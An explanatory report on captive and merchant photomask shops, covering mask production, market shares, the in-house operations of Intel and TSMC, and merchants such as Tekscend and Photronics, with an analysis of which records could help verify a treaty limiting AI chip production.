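# Captive and merchant photomask shops: what each means for verifying an AI chip treaty

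## What a mask shop does, and why some chipmakers own one

A photomask, also called a mask or reticle, is a flat plate of quartz or glass that carries the pattern for one printing step of a computer chip. A fab, the plant that makes chips on silicon wafers, projects light through the mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and the optics shrink the pattern to about a quarter of its size on the plate. A chip has many layers, and each layer needs at least one mask, so every new design needs a full mask set.

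A mask shop is a factory that makes masks. A captive mask shop belongs to a chipmaker and makes masks mainly for that chipmaker's own fabs, while a merchant mask shop sells masks to other companies. Chipmakers normally choose between them based on cost and convenience, but the choice would also matter for verification if states signed a treaty limiting the production of AI chips. A verifier, meaning the treaty body or state that checks whether others keep the agreement, would want to know which fabs exist and what they print. A mask shop ordinarily has to make the masks for a new chip design before any fab can print it in volume.

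### From design file to finished plate

Photronics, an American merchant mask maker with eleven plants, describes the usual order of work in its annual report to the US securities regulator, *Form 10-K* (2025). The customer first sends a file of the circuit design, and the shop converts it into pattern data for its machines. Light blurs fine detail, so engineers cancel the blur in advance by making the shapes on the plate slightly different from those the chipmaker wants on the wafer. This technique is called optical proximity correction.

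A mask writer then draws the pattern on a mask blank, a coated plate with no pattern yet. The usual blank is a glass plate with a film that blocks light and a layer of photoresist on top, according to the *有価証券報告書* (2026), the annual securities report of Tekscend Photomask, a large Japanese merchant. The writer uses a laser or electron beams, which chemically change the photoresist where they strike it. The most advanced writers use many electron beams at once. Developing washes away part of the resist, and etching removes the film underneath wherever the resist is gone, leaving the pattern in the film.

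Masks for deep ultraviolet light (DUV) let light through in some places and block it in others. Glass absorbs extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which chipmakers use for the finest layers, so an EUV mask reflects the light instead and needs a different kind of blank.

After etching, the shop inspects the plate for defects and checks it against the customer's design data. Tekscend Photomask notes that a single defect can send a plate through repair and inspection several times, which makes delivery dates hard to promise. Once the plate passes, the shop cleans it and, if the customer needs one, mounts a pellicle, a thin transparent film that keeps particles out of focus. The shop then inspects the mask a final time and ships it in a rigid plastic container.

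The inspection step matters to a verifier because the shop then has the physical mask, the file it should match, and machines built to compare the two. An inspector checking whether a mask belonged to a declared design would need to make much the same comparison. Any competent shop, captive or merchant, already has the equipment to do this. The difficulty is getting access to that equipment and to a design file the inspector can trust.

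Mask shops fill orders quickly. Photronics sometimes has to deliver the first few masks of a set within 24 hours of receiving the data, and a large part of its orders ship within one day to three weeks, though the backlog for some products can stretch to two or three months. Tekscend Photomask says its most advanced masks take about two weeks and older types two or three days. An inspector who visited a shop once a quarter would find most of the masks made since the last visit already gone, and would have to rely on the shop's records or some form of continuous monitoring to check what it had made.

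A mask shop stays involved with a mask after delivering it at the start of a product. Repeated exposure makes a cloudy deposit called haze grow on the mask's surface, and someone then has to take the mask out of use and clean it. A fab that runs for years therefore needs continuing mask maintenance.

### How many masks a chip needs

Tom's Hardware reported in *New chip crunch looming?* (2023) that older manufacturing processes need around 30 masks for a design. The most advanced processes of that time often needed between 70 and 80, and some designs needed more than 100. Nvidia put the number at 89 for its H100 AI processor. A current AI chip may need more or fewer masks than this early-2020s product. Additional layers require more masks, but EUV can print in one exposure a fine layer that DUV has to split over several, each with its own mask. A fab that has only DUV will therefore need more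 masks for the same density of circuits.

A few critical masks in a set carry the finest patterns and need the best mask writers, while the rest are coarser and can be made on older machines. All of them must line up on the wafer within tight limits, and masks from different makers tend to deviate in different ways. According to Tekscend Photomask, this is why a chipmaker that buys masks from outside normally orders the whole set from one vendor. That vendor then has the pattern data for every layer of the chip, so an inspector could find the complete design in that vendor's files. If the chipmaker split its order, each vendor would have only part of the design.

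### Why own a shop, and why not

The most obvious argument against owning a mask shop is the price of the machines. Castellano (2000), in *Photomask market prospect brighter; industry consolidation continues*, reported that the largest supplier's electron-beam and laser writers cost $6 million to $13 million each, and that accessories and upgrades could add $1 million to $9 million apiece. Chipmakers were getting rid of their shops. Hitachi and Toshiba had sold shops to Dai Nippon Printing, Sony to Toppan, Motorola to Photronics, and Hewlett-Packard and Hyundai to DuPont Photomasks. Castellano still listed fifteen companies with captive shops in the United States, several of them quite small, but many were already sending their harder work to merchants instead of buying new tools.

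A mask writer costs the same whether it is busy or idle. A merchant can keep it busy with work from many customers (Photronics sold to about 636 in its 2025 financial year), but a chipmaker with only a few new designs a year cannot. Photronics attributes the wave of sales and closures to this lack of scale and to the growing complexity and cost of the equipment. Costs have risen since then, and Photronics expects capital spending of about $330 million in its 2026 financial year, which also covers masks for flat-panel displays.

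Scale can also be a reason to own a mask shop, because a very large chipmaker that constantly introduces new designs and processes can keep its own mask writers busy. Memory chipmakers, for example, sell the same few products in enormous quantities, and Tekscend Photomask links their high share of in-house masks to the pursuit of economies of scale. Logic chips, such as processors, vary more by application, and the rising cost of equipment has led their makers to send more mask work to merchant shops.

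A fab earns nothing from a new design until the masks arrive, so merchants build plants near their customers. A chipmaker with its own shop can also decide which job comes first, while a merchant has to balance the demands of competing clients. The advantage is probably larger in process development, where engineers repeatedly print a test wafer, find a fault and change the mask, and each round takes days. Photronics, a merchant, reports that some captive shops at one stage invested faster than merchants to reach milestones on their technology roadmaps.

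Secrecy is another reason to have a captive shop, though it is hard to judge how strong a reason. A merchant receives its customers' circuit designs in confidence, and some of those customers compete with one another. Hundreds of firms evidently accept this. But a company working on a process that nobody else has may prefer to keep its designs and mask recipes in-house, because no confidentiality agreement gives quite the same assurance.

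Many chipmakers use both captive and merchant mask shops, so the two terms describe shops more accurately than chipmakers. According to Photronics, most chipmakers with captive shops maintain business and technical relationships with merchants, and on rare occasions a captive shop sells masks to another firm. Tekscend Photomask, a merchant, takes orders that captive shops lack the capacity to fill.

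### The captive share of the market

Captive shops' share of the world's mask output more than doubled between 2003 and 2017, according to annual estimates by SEMI, the trade association of the chip equipment and materials industry.

| Year | All mask sales (US$ billion) | Captive share | Merchant sales (US$ billion, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | – | 31% | – |
| 2012 | – | 42% | – |
| 2013 | 3.1 | 49% | 1.6 |
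| 2014 | 3.2 | 53% | 1.5 |
| 2015 | 3.3 | 56% | 1.5 |
| 2016 | 3.3 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 2017 | 3.75 | 65% | 1.3 |
| 2018 | 4.0 | 64% | 1.5 |

Evertiq's *Record semiconductor photomask sales of $3.7 billion in 2017* and SEMI's own release on the 2017 market both give the captive share as 31% in 2013, which is almost certainly a misprint for 2003. When the 2013 results came out, Semiconductor Digest reported SEMI's figure for the captive share that year as 49%, up from 42% in 2012, and gave 31% for 2003. Its article a year later, *SEMI reports 2014 semiconductor photomask sales of $3.2B*, repeated both the 49% and the 31%, and SEMI (2019) also gave 31% for 2003. The misprint would make a rise that took fourteen years appear to have taken only four.

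In *Renaissance in the Photomask Market*, SEMI attributes the rise in captive shops' share to the growing capital outlay that leading-edge masks require. Castellano and Photronics, however, say the cost of equipment led chipmakers to give up their shops. Both accounts can be true if the deciding factor is a chipmaker's size relative to the price of the tools. Rising prices drove out the small and medium-sized owners, while the few very large chipmakers that remained at the leading edge could afford to spend ahead of the merchants, and did so heavily in 2011 and 2012. SEMI (2016) acknowledged that exchange rates exaggerated the rise, because a weak yen reduced the Japanese merchants' revenue when SEMI converted it into dollars.

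The 64% for 2018 seems to be the last share in SEMI's free releases. SEMI still surveys the market every year but sells the results, and a single-user copy of its *Photomask Market Characterization Report* (2026) costs a non-member $2,500. The public evidence for the years since 2018 comes mostly from merchants. Photronics reports that market share has lately been moving toward merchants. Tekscend Photomask's results briefing for investors, *2026年3月期 通期 決算説明会* (2026), puts merchant sales at $1.2 billion in 2016 and $2.1 billion in 2024 and forecasts $3.4 billion for 2030. The 2016 number agrees with the calculation from SEMI's data, but the later ones are the company's own estimates or come from research that it paid for. Growth in merchant sales also does not prove that merchants gained share, since captive output may have grown just as quickly.

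Merchants report that captive shops are concentrating their capacity on the most advanced processes and sending out other advanced work. Tekscend Photomask said in its *2027年3月期 第1四半期 決算説明会* (2026) that this was still happening in August 2026. The AI boom has also left memory makers short of in-house capacity since late in the financial year that ended in March 2026. So even if merchants now hold a larger part of the market, the masks that stay inside chipmakers are disproportionately those for the most advanced chips, which matter most for an AI treaty.

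### Two questions for a verifier

Suppose the treaty requires each state to report its fabs and open them to monitoring, which makes them declared facilities. The verifier then wants to know whether the state has any hidden fabs, meaning undeclared ones that make chips outside the monitored supply chain. A hidden fab would defeat the treaty however well inspectors watched the others. The verifier also wants to know whether the declared fabs make only the designs they have declared, because a plant licensed to make car electronics might secretly make AI chips.

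Masks are relevant to both questions. A mask set is evidence that somebody intends to print a particular design, but it is poor evidence of how many chips they print. Photronics warns investors that demand for masks depends mainly on design activity and need not rise when chip sales do. The same set can serve a short production run or a very long one, so a fab that made twice its permitted number of a declared AI chip might order hardly any extra masks. If the treaty limits the number of chips, inspectors will have to count wafers or finished chips.

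For the questions that masks can help answer, it matters a good deal whether the order crossed a company boundary. Suppose a chipmaker buys a set of 80 masks from a merchant. Before ordering, the chipmaker has usually had to approve the specific writers and inspection machines that the merchant will use, often plant by plant. The two firms agree a price, the chipmaker sends the design data, the merchant sends an invoice, a carrier signs for the masks and collects them, and the chipmaker pays by bank transfer. If the masks cross a border, there are customs papers too. Each firm keeps its own books and has its own staff and auditors. A verifier with access to both sets of records can compare them, and anyone who wanted to conceal the order would have to falsify both in the same way.

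If the same chipmaker makes the set in its own shop, the physical work hardly changes. The mask writer runs for as many hours, and the shop uses at least as many blanks. But the design file passes between departments, the company needs no invoice, and the plates may travel no further than the next building. One management controls every record of the job. Inspectors can still compare the shop's output with the masks that the declared fabs received, and an unexplained surplus could point to a hidden fab or an undeclared design. But they would have to make that comparison inside the company, using logs the company wrote, or install their own instruments.

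A merchant's records do have weaknesses. Photronics identifies its largest customers in its annual report only as A, B and C. Public documents therefore give a verifier only a general sense of the business, and a treaty would have to provide a right to see the order book. Some buyers are design companies without fabs, so the delivery address is a better clue to where the chips get printed than the name on the invoice. Comparing a merchant's records with a chipmaker's is useful only if the two firms are independent of each other. A government determined to conceal a fab could probably pressure a merchant within its own borders as easily as a chipmaker, in which case the second set of records adds very little. Records from a merchant in another country, under another government, are much better evidence.

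A captive shop still needs blanks, pellicles and machines, which few companies can supply. Photronics gets its blanks primarily from Japanese and South Korean suppliers and often waits twelve months or more for imaging and inspection equipment. Unless a chipmaker makes all these things itself, its suppliers will have records of its purchases, even if no other company has records of its masks. Those purchase records can establish that a mask shop exists and give a rough idea of how much it could produce, but they contain nothing about the designs the shop wrote onto masks.

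The same difference affects SEMI's own statistics on a small scale. Its analysts estimate the market using interviews with the major suppliers, a questionnaire, a model of demand and company accounts. They can check a listed merchant's answers against its audited accounts, which record sales to customers as revenue. A captive shop's masks produce no outside sales to report, so the estimate of their value depends more on the model and on what the owner chooses to disclose.

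## TSMC and Intel: advanced masks made inside the company

Intel and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) both make advanced masks in their own shops. Intel designs processors and prints them in its own fabs, and it also makes chips for some outside customers. TSMC is a foundry, a company that prints chips designed by its customers. An inspector would find much the same machines in both companies' mask shops, but the companies differ in how many outsiders know which designs those machines are used for.

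### Intel's two mask sites

Intel's mask unit, Intel Mask Operations, has two main sites, one in Santa Clara, California, that dates from 1986 and one in Hillsboro, Oregon, that dates from 2014 (Intel, 2026). The unit makes masks, including EUV masks, for manufacturing processes from the 32 nm generation to the newer 1.4 nm generation. A leading-edge chip now needs more than 100 masks. A chip on the much older 14 nm process needed 70, according to Intel's *Press Kit*.

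The two sites supply fabs in Oregon, Arizona, Ireland and Israel. Intel has fabs in Hillsboro itself, so some masks only have to cross town. But Ireland is about 8,000 km from Santa Clara and Israel about 12,000 km, and Intel lists no mask shop in either country. Evidently a captive shop doesn't have to be near the fab it serves, and its masks still have to be shipped. Each plate is six inches square and a quarter of an inch thick, so a hundred weigh a little over 30 kg before packing. A whole mask set fits into a few crates, and nobody watching a fab from outside would notice it arrive.

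These shipments continue after a fab has its first set of masks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel expands production of photomasks in California*, EUV tools tend to damage masks over time even when a pellicle protects them. A fab in Ireland that prints EUV layers will therefore keep needing replacements from the United States. Intel files a customs declaration for each of those shipments even though it sells nothing, but not for masks it sends from Oregon to Arizona.

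Intel has broken ground on a new 107,000-square-foot mask facility at its Santa Clara site that will eventually make leading-edge EUV masks, according to *Intel Expands Photomask Operations*, by the trade journalist Mark LaPedus. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a local newspaper that instead gives 107,000 square feet as the size of the plot, which will hold two three-story buildings. TrendForce also notes that chip projects in the United States must break ground by the end of 2026 to qualify for a 35% tax credit.

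Neither account gives the project's cost. For comparison, an executive at the equipment maker Applied Materials told the trade journalist Jeff Chappell in about 2013 that a production line for 45 nm masks cost between $200 million and $500 million. Intel's new line will produce masks that are much harder to make than those.

Chappell also reported that a chipmaker can test a new mask on wafers in its own fab, which a merchant cannot do. An inspector at a chipmaker can therefore also check what a mask is for by examining the wafers that the company printed with it.

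### Does TSMC send masks from Taiwan to Arizona?

TSMC runs the world's largest mask making operation, according to *Mask Services*, its web page for customers. One computer system links the mask services at its different fabs. Most of those fabs are close together. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that TSMC has eleven fabs in Taiwan, no two of them more than three hours apart by car. A mask shop at any one of them could supply the others by road within a working day.

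TSMC's fab in Phoenix, Arizona, began production in the first half of 2025. The company's job advertisements show that it makes at least some of the fab's masks in Phoenix, rather than getting them all from Taiwan. In April 2026 TSMC (2026) advertised for an engineer to work in its "leading-edge photomask making facility" there. The facility makes both EUV and optical masks, and its work includes writing, inspection, repair and cleaning. TSMC (2026) advertised a similar post in May, for the fab that makes 4 nm chips.

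TSMC was already hiring for this work a year earlier. In an April 2025 advertisement for an *EBO / Mask Reticle Technician* (EBO is TSMC's name for its mask unit), the company described shifts of 12 to 13 hours, with technicians rotating between four sections: process, cleaning, inspection and repair. ABC15, a Phoenix television station, later interviewed one of these technicians inside the plant while he checked a pattern against its reference.

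Job advertisements are good evidence that a shop exists, but they give little indication of how much it makes. The engineer's duties in 2026 still included installing new mask equipment, so the shop was probably still growing, and it may make only some of the masks that Phoenix uses. TSMC does not appear to have said publicly whether Taiwan supplies the rest. The Phoenix fab's first mask sets could well have come from Taiwan, since the fab started with a process that TSMC had already run there for more than two years.

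TSMC also does not appear to have published which mask shops supply its other foreign fabs, two in China, one in Japan and one in Washington State. Any of these fabs without its own mask shop has to get masks from another TSMC site or from a merchant, and in most cases those masks would cross a border. The clearest public evidence of masks travelling long distances within one company therefore comes from Intel, though it is reasonable to infer that TSMC's masks do so too.

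The Phoenix shop changes what a verifier can learn from customs records. If Taiwan made all of Arizona's masks, American customs would have a record of every one. When Phoenix makes a mask itself, only the blank is imported, and the finished mask may never leave the site. Patel and colleagues found that Arizona still relies largely on TSMC's suppliers and engineers in Asia, so the blanks probably come from there too.

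Mask patterns can arrive over a network. In May 2026 TSMC sought an engineer in Phoenix to handle incoming designs, convert the patterns and verify the mask data, working closely with mask engineers in Taiwan, according to TSMC's *Photomask Data Preparation/System Administration Engineer* (2026). A verifier relying on customs records would miss designs sent to Arizona this way.

It is hard to tell from outside how much the two companies spend on mask making. TSMC's finance chief said 10% to 20% of the 2026 capital budget would go to advanced packaging, testing, mask making "and others" combined, according to AllMind AI, which carries transcripts of earnings calls. TSMC also counts mask making as part of the foundry business when it estimates the size of its market. Neither TSMC nor Intel appears to publish how many people work in its mask shops.

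### Who outside the company knows about a mask set

TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report. At 30 masks each, a typical number for older processes, those products would need about 380,000 masks, though related products may share some. Nearly every mask set began with another company's design. That company has its own copy of the design file, a record of the day it sent the file to TSMC, and a bill, because customers bear the one-off cost of masks. TSMC offers to put several customers' prototypes on one shared mask set to reduce that cost.

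Other firms may know of the design too. Few chip designers do everything themselves, and TSMC's list of partners includes 37 suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, 29 design centers and 13 makers of design software. Not all of them work on any one chip, but an AI processor that an American company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan will leave records with several firms, some of them subject to a different government from the one that could pressure TSMC.

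TSMC's captive shop is like a merchant shop in that a customer outside the company has a file that an inspector could compare with the mask. The inspector could also sort TSMC's mask jobs into those with an outside customer and those without. The second group would include test patterns for TSMC's own process development, which are legitimate but would be harder for an inspector to confirm.

The customer knows that it ordered a design, but it may not know how many copies of each mask TSMC wrote, and a spare copy would be useful to a hidden fab. When several customers share a set of prototype masks, each knows only its own part of each mask.

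Intel usually has no outside customer for an inspector to ask. LaPedus reports that its mask unit mainly serves Intel's internal needs, although it also makes masks for the company's foundry business. Intel designs its own processors, writes the masks and prints the wafers. Its software and equipment suppliers may know that it is working on a new product, but none of them needs a copy of the finished design. If a company organized like Intel made masks for an undeclared AI chip, an inspector might find no independent file to compare them with. If Intel's foundry business grows, its position will become more like TSMC's.

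Any masks that Intel or TSMC orders from a merchant leave a record at another company, which can reduce this secrecy a little. Chappell's sources told him that chipmakers with captive shops still bought standard masks for coarser layers, and wanted a merchant as a backup in case of a disaster at their own shop. But an inspector learns least about a chip from its coarse layers, and neither Intel nor TSMC appears to publish how much of its mask work it now sends out.

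### The move to 6×12-inch masks

Both companies are also preparing for a change that will require new machines in almost every part of a mask shop. On 7 September 2026 TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV printing machines, formed an initiative to move the industry from six-inch masks to masks that are 12 inches long, which they announced the next day (ASML 2026). In separate statements that day, Samsung and ASML (2026) said that Samsung was joining, and Intel and ASML (2026) said that Intel had championed the larger format for more than three years. These were parallel announcements, though the press treated them as a joint effort of four companies, and they commit Intel to less than they commit TSMC. TSMC and ASML plan to have a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and printing machines ready for advanced production by 2033.

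The change comes from the optics of the newest EUV machines, called High NA for their high numerical aperture, which means they gather light over a wider angle. Their resolution is 8 nm, compared with 13 nm for current EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML*. Current machines shrink the mask pattern to a quarter of its size in both directions, and one exposure covers 26 by 33 mm of the wafer. High NA machines shrink it to a quarter in one direction and an eighth in the other, so one exposure with the same six-inch mask covers only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 square millimeters.

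Most chips for phones and personal computers fit into that area, but the largest AI chips do not. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's big processors at close to 800 square millimeters. To print a chip that large with High NA today, a chipmaker has to expose it in two halves and align them, or split the design into smaller chips. Printing in halves cuts the output of ASML's machine from as many as 175 wafers an hour to about 125, and a small error along the join can ruin the chip. A mask twice as long in the direction of the stronger reduction restores the full 26 by 33 mm field.

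Mask makers have used the six-inch format since the 1990s, and they kept it even when EUV arrived. Tom's Hardware expects the new format to need changes to nearly everything built around the old one:

- Blank makers such as AGC and Hoya need equipment that can lay an even reflective coating over twice the area.
- Mask shops need new or modified writers, etching tools, inspection and measuring machines, cleaning equipment and machines for mounting pellicles.
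- Fabs and mask shops both need larger containers, storage and automated handling, and ASML has to alter the part of its scanner that holds and moves the mask.

Nobody yet has a production line of 12-inch mask equipment, so a treaty body could in principle record every machine from the first delivery. The suppliers will be few, at least at the start, and the chips that benefit most from the larger masks are large ones such as AI processors. A complete list of where all the six-inch mask writers are would be hard to compile, because they have been on sale for decades.

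This would help only with the newest generation of chips, and only in the 2030s. Six-inch masks will stay in use alongside the larger ones, because older EUV and DUV machines need them. Someone who wanted to make AI chips in secret could keep using six-inch masks and accept slower printing or smaller chips, so finding no 12-inch tools in a country would be weak evidence that it had no hidden production.

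### What inspectors could check in a captive shop

Suppliers or customers also hold some of a captive shop's records, while others exist only inside the company.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can tell an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for writers and inspection machines | The shop and the equipment makers | Roughly how many masks the shop could make, and how advanced |
| Deliveries of blanks and pellicles | The shop and its suppliers | The largest number of masks it could have made from new blanks |
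| Design files | The shop and, at a foundry, the customer | What the mask should look like |
| Logs of data preparation, writing, inspection and repair | The company | Which masks the shop made, and when |
| Tracking and maintenance records | The company | Where each mask is now |
| Customs declarations | The company, its carrier and the customs authority | Masks that crossed a border |
| Shift notes and rosters | The company and, in memory, its staff | Who worked on a job and could answer questions about it |

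The company's own records are likely to be detailed, because it needs them to run its fabs. TSMC regularly checks its masks for scratches, particles, electrostatic damage and aging, and it could hardly do that without knowing where each one is. Technicians in Phoenix have to document their work and leave notes for the next shift. A manager who deleted a job from the central system would also have to make sure the machine logs and shift notes matched.

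Finding a declared shop of this size is easy. The *Certificate of Registration of Quality Management System to ISO 9001:2015* from the National Standards Authority of Ireland gives the street address and building number of Intel's Santa Clara mask shop. TSMC's job advertisements for Phoenix are also public. Mask making is concentrated in a few places, so inspectors at Intel's two sites could examine masks on their way to fabs in three countries. Watching each fab's deliveries would require far more inspection posts.

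The Irish certificate also shows that Intel already lets outside assessors judge its mask operation. This is some evidence that companies that guard their designs closely can admit outsiders under suitable rules, though they may object that inspectors would endanger trade secrets. A treaty inspection would be much more intrusive than a quality assessment, because the inspector would need to check whether the shop had left a mask out of the log, not just whether it follows sound procedures. That could require access to the designs themselves.

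The inspector also depends most heavily on the company for the answer to this question. In a shop that makes 10,000 masks a year, an extra set of 100 would add only 1% to output, and the company could list the missing blanks as rejects or as plates for process tests. The blank supplier's records would still match the shop's deliveries exactly. A large, busy shop is easier to find than a small one, but it also has more ordinary work in which to hide an extra job.

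Staff offer a partial check, because an employee might report a job that looked wrong. Shops like these run day and night, so many people handle a mask set before it is finished. But most technicians work on one stage and see a plate with a job number, so they would probably have no reason to suspect that a set belonged to an undeclared chip. The engineers who prepare the data are better placed to notice, but there are probably fewer of them, which would make it easier for a company to keep them quiet.

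Outside suppliers may also hold fewer useful records as large chipmakers take over more of their work. According to Daniel Nenni, an administrator of the industry forum SemiWiki, TSMC is converting an old fab in Hsinchu to make its own EUV pellicles. A forum post is weak evidence, but the plan would fit TSMC's published research on new pellicles. If TSMC does this, an inspector could no longer compare its pellicle use with an independent supplier's deliveries. Inspectors would then have to rely more on records of blanks and mask writers, which TSMC still buys from other companies, as far as its public statements show.

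## Tekscend, Photronics and DNP: masks sold to outside customers

Tekscend Photomask, Photronics and the Japanese printing group Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) sell most of the masks that chipmakers buy from outside. Tekscend's chief executive, Teruo Ninomiya, told Mynavi News that the three largest merchants hold more than 80% of the world merchant market and that Tekscend alone has 40.5%. He did not name the other two, but Chappell listed the same three leaders in about 2013, when Tekscend was still the mask business of Toppan, another printing group.

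Ninomiya did not say which year his figures describe. Tekscend Photomask, citing SEMI's market study, puts its 2024 share at 37.8%. Its share may have grown since then, or Ninomiya may have defined the market differently. The leaders have hardly changed in almost two decades. Toppan had 35% of merchant sales in 2008 and DNP had 34%, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Race tightens for photomask makers*. The analyst who provided those figures also expected another company to buy Photronics, which is still independent.

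A verifier could therefore start from a short, fairly stable list of merchants. The market study that SEMI sells includes their websites.

### Plants and customers

Tekscend and Photronics both publish the locations of their plants.

| Region | Tekscend | Photronics |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Asaka, Shiga | – |
| Taiwan | Taoyuan | Hsinchu (two plants), Taichung |
| China | Shanghai | Hefei, Xiamen |
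| South Korea | Icheon | Cheonan |
| Singapore | One plant under construction | – |
| United States | Round Rock | Allen, Boise, Brookfield |
| Europe | Dresden, Corbeil | Dresden, Bridgend |

DNP is a partner in some of these plants. In Xiamen, Photronics owns 50.01% of the business and DNP owns the rest. Photronics names DNP as a competitor only outside Taiwan and China, because the two companies have joint ventures in both. A verifier would therefore learn less from checking one merchant's books against another's in Taiwan and China, since two of the three big sellers share some of the same books.

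Tekscend is further ahead in EUV than Photronics. It has installed multi-beam writers at Asaka and Dresden, where it has begun to develop and make EUV masks, and it is working with IBM on EUV masks for 2 nm chips. Photronics has also bought a multi-beam writer, but its annual report discusses EUV mainly as a research subject, along with other masks for 7 nm and finer processes.

Both companies count masks for 28 nm and finer processes as advanced, though 28 nm is several generations older than the processes used for leading AI chips. Tekscend says these masks make up a little over 35% of its mask sales. Much of that share could come from masks for phone or car chips, so the published figures do not show how much merchants depend on AI.

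Half of Photronics' revenue comes from five customers, and the largest provides 16%. The other half comes from about 630 customers, who average less than 0.1% each. Inspectors could get to know the five large customers well. An order for a hidden fab would be easier to miss among the small customers, though a full set of advanced masks is expensive enough to look odd on a small customer's account.

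Tekscend Photomask is a newer source of public information. It filed a 273-page registration statement in September 2025, a month before its shares began trading in Tokyo, and now reports results every quarter. Masks for memory chips rose from 10% to 15% of its mask sales in the first quarter of 2026 and then fell back to 11%. Tekscend attributes the rise to AI demand and to a temporary increase in orders from one customer, which it does not name. An outsider would need the order book to find out who the customer was and what the masks were for.

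### Why merchants build near fabs

Ninomiya told Mynavi News that Tekscend has to make and ship some masks within 24 to 48 hours, while complex ones can take a week to ten days. Photronics sometimes has only 24 hours for the first few masks of a set. A fab prints a chip's layers in order, so it can start processing wafers once it has the first masks and receive the rest during production. If a later mask is delayed, the wafers have to wait.

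A 24-hour deadline leaves little time for a flight and customs clearance after the shop has written, inspected and cleaned the plate. Tekscend therefore tries to make masks in the same country as the customer. When it began building its Singapore plant in October 2025, it said the site was next to the factories of important customers, close to suppliers such as Hoya, and convenient for Changi Airport (Tekscend Photomask, 2025). It also plans to supply India from there. Tekscend expects the plant to open by March 2027. Until it opens, the company's Singapore staff only prepare mask data, and plants in other countries make the plates.

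A new merchant plant is thus some evidence of where the industry expects fabs to grow. But a region without a mask shop may still have fabs. Local demand rises and falls, and Tekscend does not want to build enough capacity in every region for the busiest month. When a local plant is full, Tekscend sends the work to a plant in another region.

Tekscend's accounts suggest that it ships many masks across borders. In the year to March 2026, customers in China accounted for 28% of its sales, but its main Shanghai subsidiary's revenue equaled only 15% of the group's. Customers in Taiwan accounted for 15% of sales, while the subsidiary there had revenue equal to 31% of the group's. This comparison is rough because the subsidiaries' figures may include work for sister plants, but the simplest explanation is that other Tekscend plants, probably including the one in Taiwan, supply a large part of what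 Chinese customers buy. Those masks would pass through customs, unlike the ones made in Shanghai.

Making masks locally saves days, which matters a lot to a company racing to sell a new phone chip but would matter much less to a government willing to wait a few extra weeks for a secret project.

### What the seller learns from one order

A merchant mask shop may learn of a foundry's plans well before it receives an order for a particular AI chip, because a foundry without its own mask shop must buy masks while it is still developing a process. Chipmakers then tend to treat those masks as the standard for production, which Tekscend Photomask says makes it technically hard for a second supplier to enter later. If a foundry buys development masks but never orders production masks from the same merchant, it may have abandoned the process, or it may have moved the work elsewhere despite the difficulty.

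With each order, the merchant receives the pattern data for all the layers, the number of masks and the precision each one needs. A set for the 65 nm process, which was new in the mid-2000s, had 40 masks, according to Silicon Semiconductor. Five were critical and another 15 were nearly as demanding. A set with many more masks, and more critical ones, is probably for a newer process.

A mask maker can also tell from the specification which type of scanner, the machine that projects the pattern onto the wafer, the mask is for. EUV masks are reflective, so no mask maker could confuse one with a DUV mask. Among DUV masks, Tekscend uses plain ones, which pass or block light, mostly for features wider than the light's wavelength. Finer features need phase-shift masks, which also alter the timing of the light waves to sharpen the image.

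The shop then makes the masks and sends them to the delivery address. The customer may contact the shop again if a mask develops haze or breaks, or if the foundry wants another copy.

| What the seller learns | What a verifier could infer | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Development masks, and requests to approve particular machines | A new fab or process may be coming | Some processes never reach production |
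| Pattern data | The size of the chip and the layout of its circuits, including the large repeated blocks common in AI processors | The data need not say what any block does |
| Number of masks, and how many are critical | Roughly how advanced the process is | A fab with EUV needs fewer masks for the same chip |
| Type of mask | Whether the fab has EUV scanners, or needs very fine DUV printing | The same type of DUV mask can serve several generations of chips |
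| Delivery address | Where the fab probably is | The address may belong to a design company or a freight agent |
| Repeat orders, cleaning and repairs | Whether the fab is still printing the chip, and whether it may have opened a second line | A fab may clean its own masks, and an extra copy may only replace a damaged one |

The pattern data are the most useful item for identifying an AI chip, and a verifier could learn something from them without understanding the whole design. The chip's outline gives its area, and software could measure how densely the smallest features are packed and how often the same block repeats. Some other chips, such as gaming graphics processors, would look similar, so the result would be a reason to ask the designer more questions but seldom proof on its own.

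Combining several details gives a much better signal than any one of them. Suppose a fab that has declared only car electronics is about to receive 90 masks for an 800-square-millimeter chip, many of them critical and none of them EUV. Together these details would justify inspecting the fab, though none is suspicious by itself, since other chips need large mask sets and car makers buy plenty of chips.

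The seller learns less about how many chips the fab makes. Masks wear out with use, so regular replacement orders suggest that the fab is printing a lot of wafers. But how fast a mask degrades depends on the light source, the layer and how the fab maintains it. Tekscend Photomask is also working with customers to reduce haze, and as it succeeds, each cleaning will correspond to more chips.

### What the seller may pass on

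Merchants promise their customers secrecy, so a verifier would currently get almost none of this information. Photronics has non-disclosure agreements with its customers, suppliers and employees. The agreements are private, but they must cover the pattern data, and they probably also cover the specifications and anything that reveals a customer's product plans. Since Photronics doesn't name its largest customers even to its shareholders, it is very unlikely to give an inspector a list of delivery addresses voluntarily.

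Governments can override some of this secrecy by law. Photronics reports that regulations require it to answer government surveys and forbid it to deal with specified countries or customers. US export rules can also apply to its plants abroad, and could prevent them from making or delivering masks for restricted companies. To obey such rules, Photronics already has to learn enough about a customer to decide whether it may supply them, and a treaty could build on those checks.

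Some details of an order are also more sensitive than others. A rival could learn a great deal from pattern data, but much less from knowing that a known foundry received 60 DUV masks in March. Customers would probably accept regular reports of mask counts, types and delivery addresses more readily than access to the patterns. If something in the reports looked wrong, an inspector could ask to examine the patterns at the shop.

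Each merchant would answer first to the government of each country where it operates. A single Tekscend order might involve data preparation in Singapore, a mask writer in Taiwan and a fab in China. Tekscend wants its plants to work as one factory and is automating how they pass orders to each other. The company could probably trace such an order easily, but a verifier would need legal access in at least two or three places to do the same.

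### How far merchants can serve as a warning point

Merchant mask shops look like a promising place to watch for hidden fabs, because there are few of them and the chipmaker doesn't control their records. A merchant also has little reason to protect a customer who breaks a treaty, since concealing an order would risk its licenses and the trust of hundreds of other customers for the price of some masks. It would be more tempted if the customer provided 16% of its revenue.

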